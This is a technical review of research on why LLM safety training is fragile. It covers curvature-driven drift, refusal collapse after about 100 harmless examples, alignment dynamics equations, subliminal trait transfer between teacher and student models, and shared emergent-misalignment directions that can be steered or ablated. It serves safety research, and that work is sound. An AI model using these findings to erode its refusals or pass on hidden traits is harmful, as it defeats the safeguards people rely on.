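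For example, suppose a model has a safety weight a and a task weight b, both starting at 0. Let the fine-tuning loss be −b + ab and the safety loss be 50a², so λ = 100. The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (0, −1), so only b moves at first. As b grows, the term ab pushes a below 0.

| Time t | Task weight b | Safety weight a | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.005 | 0.0013 |
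| 0.2 | 0.201 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | −0.081 | 0.33 |

The initial gradient has no safety component here, so a defence that removes that component only from the initial gradient has no effect. Removing it at every step would keep *a* at zero.

### Drift does not always mean damage

Springer and colleagues define an Alignment Instability Condition with three requirements. Safety sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and curvature must push towards them at a rate of at least γ. They describe degradation as "structurally inevitable" when all three requirements hold.

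Their proof that the weights drift into the subspace works for small t, provided that any initial overlap is negligible. The step from drift to damage has a gap, because the quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³. The weights as a whole move a distance proportional to t, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

An unpublished, illustrative counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt change by a + b²/2, and let the fine-tuning loss be −b·e^(−a), with both weights again starting at 0. At the start, refusal is sensitive only to a, the gradient is (0, −1), and the curvature pushes a down with γ = 1. All three requirements hold, and a drifts by about −t²/2. But gradient flow keeps a exactly equal to −b²/2, so the log-odds of refusing never change.

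Refusal survives because the sensitive direction rotates as b changes. The paper's main text treats rotation as affecting only constant factors and lower-order corrections. An appendix also requires γ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the subspace rotates, and the counterexample violates this requirement.

There is also a smaller slip. The formal definition of γ already weights the drift by the curvature, so the bound should be γ²t⁴/8, and the extra λ in the published result counts the curvature twice. (The derivation above uses an unweighted γ, so λ belongs there.)

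### Testing the premises

The theory assumes that the starting model already gives every safe answer with exactly the ideal probability. Any change then counts as a loss, even a change from one wording of a refusal to another. If the starting model is imperfect, the safety loss also has a term linear in Δθ, which can be negative, so later training could improve safety. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it amounts to assuming the quadratic lower bound on the loss directly.

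To test whether sensitivity is low-rank, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues dominated, but some concentration was guaranteed because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

No one has tested curvature coupling directly. Springer and colleagues thought γ would take too much compute to calculate, and they did not check whether the safety loss grows with the fourth power of time. The random baseline applies to Hg as well as g, so if the acceleration had no particular relation to safety, its component in the sensitive subspace would be tiny too. Assuming a large γ therefore means assuming that the task and safety are connected, and the theorem does not explain the connection.

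Their experiments test something simpler. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and asked another language model to rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the ratings for four of the datasets:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
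| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA training on either summaries or mathematics.

They then computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from each model's compressed weight changes. The score separated most of the riskier datasets from the harmless ones when all weights were trained, but not when LoRA was used. The mathematics data also had a low score, yet training on them made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did.

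The score is useful for diagnosis but can't identify the cause. It requires the finished weight update, so it can't be used to make predictions before training. It grows with the square of the update's length, so a large update can score highly whatever its direction. It depends on where the weights ended up, so it would be the same whether the initial gradient or the curvature moved them there.

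### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

Safety could depend on a few directions that matter just as much for other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and took the leading singular directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions. As controls, they used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

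Both updates overlapped with the leading alignment directions about as much as with random ones. The share of their squared length that lay along these directions grew in proportion to the number of directions, as the d/n baseline implies. But moving the weights along the leading directions increased both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness more than moving them the same distance along random directions.

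A dataset of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers gave a similar result. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness on the 1-to-5 scale when the update could use only half of the directions.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy | Harmfulness | Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Random half | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
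| Leading half | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 1.99 |

Accuracy and harmfulness rise together, but not in a fixed ratio. The leading quarter of the directions gave the 1.5B model higher accuracy than a random quarter (0.53 against 0.50) and almost the same harmfulness (1.65 against 1.64). Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that removing the harmful part of an update reduces usefulness by a proportional amount.

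This is good evidence against defences that protect the directions alignment changed most. It is weaker evidence that no safety-specific direction exists, because a large weight change can have little effect on safety, and instruction tuning teaches much besides safety. Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping hidden states, but a small difference between those states, such as one along the refusal direction, can still control behaviour.

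### Flat after alignment, sharper after harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the curvature itself at different stages of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 extra examples of refusals, after which neither model complied with any request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. They then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which took about 25 steps. Afterwards, Llama complied with 59.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen with 67.5%.

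Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison. This is fair for Qwen, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. But Llama's score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, so its training damaged much more than refusal.

For each weight matrix, they computed the largest eigenvalue of an empirical Fisher matrix, which uses fixed target answers (here, refusals) instead of answers sampled from the model. The extra safety training lowered this eigenvalue about 100-fold in most layers. Training on the 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. In a control model trained on science questions, with the correct answers as targets, the same harmless examples raised it only 1.2-fold.

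Part of the flattening could have occurred because the model had learned its targets. In the toy model with two weights, the empirical Fisher entry for a refusal target is 9(1 − p)². If the probability of refusing rises from 0.5 to 0.95, this entry falls 100-fold, although refusal depends on w₁ in the same way as before. This explanation is more plausible because the targets came from the same data as the safety training. Similarly, a rise in 1 − p from 0.05 to only about 0.17 would produce an 11.2-fold increase. But a change in p alone would scale every layer equally, so it can't explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last one became sharper.

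Safety sensitivity was also more concentrated than sensitivity on science questions. Before the extra training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. This may not mean that safety sensitivity is unusually low-rank, because refusals resemble one another more than answers about science do, and similar targets tend to produce similar gradients.

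### Recognising harm but failing to refuse

Guo and colleagues interpret the collapse as a routing failure, in which the model still detects harmful requests but its late layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

They looked for the refusal signal with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at every layer. After harmless training, the logits of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the logits of compliance tokens rose earlier and reached a higher level. So the harmless training had not erased the refusal signal, and ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero.

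They also used activation patching to put the safer model's hidden states into the damaged model. Patching after the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance logits, but a patch that late is bound to give almost the safer model's answer. The smaller effects of earlier patches are more informative. Even these results do not completely isolate the late layers, because the patch covered only one token position and later attention blocks could still read the damaged model's hidden states at the others.

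Guo and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled the gradient from openly harmful data. The model still complied with 54.6% of harmful requests, compared with 63.4% after training on random examples. When the low-conflict examples were selected by a different method, it complied with 70.6%, more than with random examples. Avoiding conflict at the start of training is therefore not enough, as Springer and colleagues argue. But these results don't show that curvature was responsible, since a gradient can differ from one harmful gradient and still overlap with the sensitive subspace.

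LoRA delayed the collapse. After 100 examples, Llama complied with 11.0% of the harmful requests, and after 5,000 with 31.2%.

### Can all three findings be true?

The two groups' measurements are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose safety depends only on weight w₁, while mathematics depends on both w₁ and w₂. Safety is then low-rank, as Springer and colleagues require, and blocking changes to w₁ also harms mathematics, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

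However, sharing w₁ makes the theory of drift less natural. If mathematics depends strongly on w₁, the gradient from training on mathematics will often have a component along w₁ from the first step, so curvature isn't needed to explain the damage. Ponkshe and colleagues found near-random overlap, but that doesn't rule this out, because they measured overlap with the directions that alignment changed most rather than the directions safety is most sensitive to.

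Low rank is also compatible with flatness, because rank describes how the eigenvalues are distributed and flatness describes how large they are. But Guo and colleagues' result does weaken the quartic law's quantitative prediction. The predicted loss, λγ²t⁴/8, is proportional to λ, so if safety training makes λ 100 times smaller, the loss shrinks by the same factor unless γ grows.

Yet a flat starting point gives little protection against a larger change. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.999, and training reduces that to 0.5. The quadratic formula, which uses the starting curvature, gives a divergence of 0.024. The true divergence is 0.69, about 29 times as large, because the curvature rises as the model becomes less certain. The formula may therefore fail well before refusals have collapsed.

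All three sets of measurements can therefore be correct without confirming Springer and colleagues' explanation of the damage. Confirming it would require measuring the initial overlap, the curvature coupling and the safety loss in a single training run.

### An equation for the probability of an aligned answer

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) studies the same fragility in the model's answers instead of its weights. Its alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. In practice, a judge model classifies answers as aligned or not.

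The derivation is short when an answer is a single token. Let π be the model's distribution over tokens, π⁺ that distribution restricted to aligned tokens and rescaled to sum to 1, and π⁻ the same for the remaining tokens. Then

π = Sπ⁺ + (1 − S)π⁻

If a training step changes the logits by Δz, softmax changes the probability of token i by about π_i(Δz_i − ⟨π, Δz⟩). Adding this up over the aligned tokens gives

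ΔS ≈ S⟨π⁺, Δz⟩ − S⟨π, Δz⟩ = S(1 − S)⟨π⁺ − π⁻, Δz⟩

Their Theorem 2.7 extends this to answers of any length. At each position, π⁺ is now the next-token distribution given that the finished answer will be aligned, π⁻ is the distribution given that it will not, and S is the probability that the finished answer will be aligned, given the tokens so far. The theorem sums the contributions of all possible beginnings of an answer, weighted by their probability.

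The factor S(1 − S) is the p(1 − p) from the toy Fisher matrix. A given change in logits changes S most when the model refuses about half the time, and hardly at all when it nearly always refuses or nearly always complies.

### The rebound and driving forces

Theorem 2.9 applies this equation to supervised fine-tuning. If the training data have the token distribution q, one step changes the logits by ηK(q − π), where K is the neural tangent kernel. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative structure of the kernel stays stable during training. For a single token and a single prompt,

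ΔS ≈ ηS(1 − S) · [ ⟨π⁺ − π⁻, Kq⟩ − ⟨π⁺ − π⁻, Kπ⟩ ]

They call the part with q the driving force and the part with π, including its minus sign, the rebound force. In the simplest case K is the identity matrix, so that training on one token does not directly change the logits of others. The rebound force then becomes

−S Σ(π⁺_i)² + (1 − S) Σ(π⁻_i)²

The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated a distribution is. The sum is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0.5 if two tokens share it equally.

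Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.8 and divides its compliant answers equally between "Sure" and "Here". Now train it on data that contain only these two compliant answers, in equal proportions:

| The model's refusals | Rebound force | Driving force | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Sorry" | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.19η |
| "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" equally | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.13η |

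The model with only one way of refusing loses its refusals faster. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend varied data for safety training.

The names of the two forces suggest more than the equation contains. The rebound force is the model's part of q − π, so it acts only during training, and the two forces cancel when the data match the model's distribution. The equation also doesn't include the model's pretrained state. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally narrow, the rebound force pushes S towards 0.5, whatever S was before alignment.

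Huang and colleagues also argue that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are especially easy to reverse. In the example with only "Sorry", raising S from 0.8 to 0.99 strengthens the combined force from −1.2 to about −1.5. But the factor S(1 − S) falls from 0.16 to about 0.01, so S changes much more slowly. The log-odds of an aligned answer still fall faster, because converting the change in S to log-odds cancels this factor.

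### Narrow refusals and the speed of reversal

The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in a large model, so they tested whether training followed the expected patterns. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B that had received a short round of instruction tuning. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already showed signs of safety training. Models trained on safe answers quickly lost their safety gains when training switched to unsafe ones, however long the safe training had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice returned to normal just as readily when training switched to good advice.

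To test the effect of narrow safety data, the researchers paired the HEx-PHI prompts with four kinds of safe answer: one fixed refusal, ten refusal templates, answers written by Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. More varied data produced higher safety scores. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on narrower data lost safety faster during later training, whether on harmful answers or on the harmless Alpaca data.

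This agrees with the theory, but the datasets differed in more than variety. A fixed refusal is one short sentence, while a written answer can explain the refusal or offer an alternative. Longer answers also supply more training tokens, so the varied datasets may have taught the models more about safety as well as more ways of expressing it.

### Faster re-alignment

Two models can have the same alignment score S and still respond differently to the same training. Let S be the probability of refusal, and suppose a model refuses half the time, with "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" equally likely and two equally likely compliant tokens. With an identity kernel, the first step of training on "Sorry" raises S by 0.125η. If earlier training had taught the model to prefer "Sorry", and later training had brought S back to 0.5 but left 90% of the refusals as "Sorry", the same step would raise S by 0.185η,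 about 48% more.

Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming and tested it in three stages. They trained models in one direction for different numbers of steps, trained them in the opposite direction until their scores returned to the starting level, and then repeated the original training. After the reversal, scores matched to within half a percentage point for safety and film-review sentiment, and to within three points for misalignment. In every setting, models with longer original training learned faster the second time. The researchers report learning curves but no single speed-up factor.

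They also checked directly for traces of the original training. The table shows the average log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B gave to the original training answers after its score had returned to the starting level, in one of three repeated runs:

| Steps of original training | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 | −3.000 | −2.318 |
| 128 | −1.152 | −2.893 | −2.080 |
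| 1,024 | −1.041 | −2.874 | −2.131 |

For safe answers, the rise from −1.376 to −1.041 means the typical token probability increased from about 25% to 35%. The difference between 0 and 128 steps is hard to interpret because the model with 0 steps had not been through the opposite training either. That training may have taught the other models something about the format or subject of the answers. Comparing 128 with 1,024 steps avoids most of this problem. Probabilities rose with longer original training for safe answers and reviews in all three runs, but irregularly for misaligned answers.

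An aligned model that loses its refusals may therefore regain them quickly. But the misalignment results suggest that a model behaving normally after corrective training may need only a little harmful training to misbehave again.

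## Whether separate training runs find the same direction

Most of the results so far come from single training runs. If separate runs changed hidden states along the same direction, researchers could find that direction once and use it to audit or correct many models. To test whether runs share a direction, they need a way to compare directions across runs, because a model's behaviour does not determine the coordinates of its hidden states.

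### Same outputs, different geometry

As noted earlier, multiplying every final hidden state by an invertible matrix A leaves the outputs unchanged if the unembedding vectors compensate. The matrix that compensates is the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ:

⟨Ah, A⁻ᵀe_y⟩ = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀe_y = ⟨h, e_y⟩

The geometry can still change a great deal. Suppose A triples the second coordinate, so that A⁻ᵀ divides it by three:

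| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on prompt 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Shift on prompt 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Cosine between the shifts | 0.8 | 0 |
| Effective rank at 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Preference vector v | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dot product of shift 1 with v | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of shift 1 with v | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The dot product with the preference vector survives because it determines the margin. The cosines and the effective rank do not.

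Tripling one gain in the final normalisation and dividing the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by three produces this change in a Llama-type model, provided the model does not reuse those vectors to represent its input. Between layers, the normalisation steps depend on the length of the hidden state, so essentially only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling are possible. These preserve cosines within one model, but two separately trained models could still differ by a rotation, which would make a cosine between their directions meaningless.

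Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model. They argue that researchers must show the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

### A cosine that does not depend on the coordinates

Park and colleagues propose a different inner product. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. For two differences of unembedding vectors, a and b, they replace the dot product with

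⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀC⁻¹b

A change of coordinates changes C as well as the vectors, and the two changes cancel in the product. The matching product for activation shifts is Δh₁ᵀ C Δh₂. This is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes that the two shifts cause, so the cosine computed with this product is the correlation between the two lists of logit changes. If C is the identity matrix in the table's original coordinates, the cosine between the shifts is 0.8 in both columns.

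Park and colleagues chose this inner product to make concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as a word's language and gender can. That requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principle for doing so. In Llama-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped.

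*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. High dimensions and rescaling by the covariance can both produce it. This weakens the claim that the product reveals how a model organises concepts, but the product still does not depend on the choice of coordinates. However, the product applies only to the final hidden state, and most steering experiments use earlier layers.

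Some properties also hold across models without requiring a choice of inner product. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem by which, under certain conditions, particular linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. Two fine-tuned models rarely have exactly the same output distribution, so the theorem rarely applies to them directly.

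### Why a common starting model helps

Two runs from one base model begin with the same hidden states in the same coordinates, so if training changes each model only a little, researchers can compare the two shifts in hidden states directly. The runs also begin with the same kernel, so any difference between their first steps comes from the training data and settings.

Subtracting hidden states is not a valid way to compare unrelated models. Suppose one model is an exact copy of another, except that a matrix Q rotates all its hidden states and its weights compensate. The two models behave identically, yet subtracting their hidden states gives (Q − I)h(x), which looks like a large shift that depends on the input. Hidden states with different numbers of dimensions cannot be subtracted.

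### The shared-initialisation theorem

The best-known proof about a common starting point comes from Cloud and colleagues' 2025 work on subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for cats, generated seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences. A student trained on these data often acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out explicit references to it.

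In the theorem, a teacher and a student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher makes a small weight change Δ_T. The student then takes one small gradient step, Δ_S, to imitate the teacher's outputs on inputs that can be unrelated to what the teacher learned. The theorem shows that Δ_S has a nonnegative dot product with Δ_T.

The proof is short if the student minimises half the squared difference between the outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs have changed by JΔ_T. The student's gradient step is then

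Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and its dot product with the teacher's change is

⟨Δ_S, Δ_T⟩ = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

This is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs the student imitates. If the teacher changed by taking one gradient step on its own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss to first order, even though the student never trained on it.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b. Its preference for cats is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + b. Training raises the teacher's a by 0.1, so the teacher's output on the number prompt also rises by 0.1. With η = 0.5, both weights rise by 0.05 in a student that started with the same weights. The student's output on the number prompt now matches the teacher's, and its preference for cats has risen by 0.05.

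A student with different starting weights may have different derivatives. If its number output is b − a, the same imitation step raises b by 0.05 and lowers a by 0.05. This student also matches the teacher's number output, but its preference for cats has fallen.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the dot product. If the student imitates a single output, its step follows that output's gradient, which could be almost perpendicular to Δ_T. The guarantee is also local, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not ensure alignment at later steps, once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers.

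Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for predictions instead of weights. Their teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, and the student imitates only extra "ghost" outputs that nobody trained, on inputs of random noise. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher takes one step on one image, the student's digit scores on that image change by approximately

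Δz ≈ ηη_T MMᵀ(−∇_z ℓ_T)

Here η_T is the teacher's learning rate, ℓ_T is its loss and M links the digit outputs to the ghost outputs. A matrix of the form MMᵀ cannot reverse a vector's direction, so the student's scores cannot move against the teacher's learning signal. Over many training steps the symmetry is no longer exact, because the two models' derivatives increasingly differ.

The theorem covers a student that imitates a particular teacher. In two safety-training runs, neither model normally imitates the other, so none of this implies that two fine-tunes on separate datasets will converge.

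### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that a common starting point might be necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary because the student can recover the right trait from a change in the data only if it shares the teacher's internal structure.

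Later experiments have shown that this is too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They compared each student's probability of naming that animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and the median gain among those students alone.

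| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
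| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" in this table means the random weights before pretraining. The theorem assumes the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, so it applies only to the "same model" rows. Transfer is by far the strongest in those rows, as we would expect from the theorem, but weaker transfer also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply. In OLMo, sharing initial weights did not increase transfer when the training corpora differed.

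Some of the signal may not depend on the model's internal structure. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number came first. In Pythia, these data still produced 40–92% of the same-model transfer, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. The subject of the data also affects transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that others have found transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings.

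The advantage of a shared model also depends on how the student learns. When Pythia students generated their own text and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

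The Pythia figures for number sequences are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability. The behaviours were also harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

### A misalignment direction shared by several fine-tunes

Emergent misalignment provides a more direct test, because researchers can train the same model separately on several harmful datasets and compare the results. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA on every weight matrix (336 adapters in total). The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.8% of the time, according to a GPT-4o judge.

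The vector for each of the 48 layers is the mean hidden state over all tokens of misaligned answers minus the mean over all tokens of aligned answers. Like the refusal direction, these vectors are not activation shifts. Adding a vector to the original chat model at any single layer from 12 to 31 induced misalignment, in up to 50% of answers for the central layers.

The transfer test used the layer-24 direction from a much smaller fine-tune on the same medical data, with nine rank-1 adapters. Ablating this direction at every layer reduced that model's misalignment from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating it in a 336-adapter model trained to recommend dangerous extreme sports reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. A single direction from one dataset therefore accounted for most of the misbehaviour that another dataset had produced.

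The agreement is harder to see in the weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter and found that B, the fixed vector that the adapter adds, had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

The two vectors nevertheless had related effects on later layers, where the changes they caused in the hidden states had a cosine of 0.42. Ablating the misalignment direction from the B vector reduced misalignment by 30%, while ablating it from the hidden states at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. Two runs can therefore behave similarly even when their directions look almost unrelated at the layer where training adds them, so a low cosine at one layer is weak evidence that the runs learned different things.

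### Adapters that stayed closer to medicine

The nine-adapter model also learned something specific to its training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used the adapters' activations to predict whether an answer was misaligned and whether it was about medicine. Six adapters, in layers 15, 16, 17, 22, 28 and 29, helped detect misalignment in general. Two, in layers 21 and 23, helped distinguish medical misalignment from other kinds.

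They then strengthened each group separately and asked questions that did not mention medicine:

| Adapters | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Six general adapters strengthened | 52% | no harmful answers about medicine |
| Two medical adapters strengthened | 75% | 7.7% of answers medically misaligned |
| Medical strengthened, general reversed | 13% | 30% of answers discussed medicine |

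Normally only 1% of answers discussed medicine, so the two medical adapters carried information about the subject. But strengthening only these two also produced more misalignment than strengthening the six general adapters did, and most of that misalignment was unrelated to medicine.

The same researchers later argued that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, in which a model could learn to give bad advice on only one subject. If so, different harmful datasets would tend to lead to the same general solution. The transfer result fits that account, but it also fits the simpler possibility that the chat model already had a misalignment direction and each dataset activated it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues favour the view that the direction was already present. Both accounts assume that the fine-tunes started from the same chat model, so neither implies that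 unrelated models would have matching directions.

### Moving a direction between model families

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer directions between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B. He fine-tuned each instruction-tuned model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each direction is a mean activation shift, calculated as the fine-tuned model's average final-layer hidden state minus the original model's on the same 115 prompts.

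The outcome was code spillover, meaning answers that contain code or refer to insecure programming when the question does not call for it. Each model gave 4 such answers to the 115 prompts before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards. Spillover is easy to count, but it is not the same as harmful advice.

Syed transferred a direction between models by fitting a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's. He used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. He then subtracted the mapped direction from the target model's hidden state and compared the effect with three controls of equal length: a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or source model. A direction failed a control if the control had at least half the direction's effect.

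| Direction from | Applied to | Fewer answers with code, out of 115 | Controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 38 | none |
| Llama | Llama | 51 | none |
| Ministral | Ministral | 38 | none |
| Gemma | Gemma | 21 | random, for one of four seeds |
| Gemma | Qwen | 43 | random, wrong source or layer |
| Qwen | Llama | 46 | all three |
| Gemma | Llama | 23 | all three |
| Qwen | Ministral | 25 | random, perpendicular |
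| Gemma | Ministral | 20 | all three |
| Ministral | Llama | 13 | all three |

The other six pairs of models showed almost no effect. Syed concludes that directions are specific within a model, but that mapped directions change behaviour only about as well as random ones. The test supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a result also counted as a failure when a control was only half as effective as the mapped direction. Even so, the large reductions in the lower half of the table are not evidence of a shared misalignment direction.

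Random directions had little effect on Llama when scaled to the length of Llama's own direction, but a large effect when scaled to the length of a mapped one. The most likely explanation is that the mapped vectors were longer, and that adding a vector of that length in almost any direction disrupted the model enough to stop it writing code.

Even the within-model result may depend on a narrow mechanism. Syed changed the final layer's hidden state only at the last token of the prompt. No layer comes after the final one, so the change directly affects only the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer can change only because the first token did.

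Syed also fine-tuned Qwen on secure code as a control and reports an effect size of exactly 0.0 for the resulting direction. An exact zero is hard to explain, because any change in the average hidden state separates the two models at least slightly along the direction of that change. An inactive adapter would produce the same result, so the control needs checking before anyone uses it as evidence that the direction is specific to insecure code.

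The transfers could have failed even if all four families share a direction, because the data left most of each map undetermined. Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts, while the hidden states have well over a thousand dimensions.

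## What low rank and reversibility show about the depth of alignment

One vector may still describe most of what a single training run changed, even if separate runs share no direction. Raina and colleagues infer from such a vector that DPO teaches a model how to behave, not what to believe. Their evidence for this claim about the model's values covers only its hidden states and answers.

### From a vector to a claim about values

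The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. DPO shifts hidden states almost entirely along one direction.
2. Subtracting the shift restores the base model's behaviour.
3. The rest of the model's internal structure stays the same.
4. Therefore DPO changed the model's behaviour but not its values.

The conclusion follows only if a real change in values would have to be high-rank, hard to reverse or visible throughout the model. Raina and colleagues don't argue for this assumption, and they didn't test what the model believes or values.

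A hypothetical agent shows that the assumption is false. It scores each plan as benefit − w × harm and picks the plan with the highest score. Plan A has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 4, and plan B has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 0. When w = 0, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so the agent picks A. After training raises w to 1, A scores 1 and B still scores 3, so the agent picks B.

If the agent's state stores benefit, harm and score as three numbers, training has shifted only the score, so the shift has rank 1 and the estimates of benefit and harm are unchanged. Subtracting the shift makes the agent pick plan A again. All three premises are true, yet the trained agent cares about harm, to the extent that such a simple agent can care about anything.

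A high-rank change can also be shallow. Suppose a model memorises refusals to 1,000 specific requests without learning a general value, and its hidden state shifts in a different direction for each request. The overall change has a high rank, and no single vector can undo it.

### Simple results from complicated computations

The first premise is only partly true of released chat models, where one direction captures most of the shift but dozens more appear after centring. Nakamura found that contrasts unrelated to safety are also low-rank, so even an exactly one-dimensional shift would reveal little about values.

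Rank also describes the result of a computation, not the computation itself. Suppose we train a model to recognise prime numbers, and it adds a vector u to the hidden state whenever the number in the prompt is prime. The shift has rank 1 however many layers and neurons the model uses to test the number. Nakamura makes the same point about safety training, where a distributed, nonlinear computation will look low-rank if it writes its result into a few directions.

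This matters most at the last layer, where Raina and colleagues took their main measurements. There the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" depends only on the component along their preference vector, so anything that affects the choice, from a memorised phrase to a long chain of reasoning about consequences, must act through that component.

### What subtraction can restore

The second premise is almost trivial if we subtract each prompt's own shift. By definition, h_after − Δh = h_before, so subtracting Δh from the final hidden state restores the base model's outputs exactly, as long as training did not change the unembedding vectors. The same subtraction would also restore the base model's outputs if training had taught the model French.

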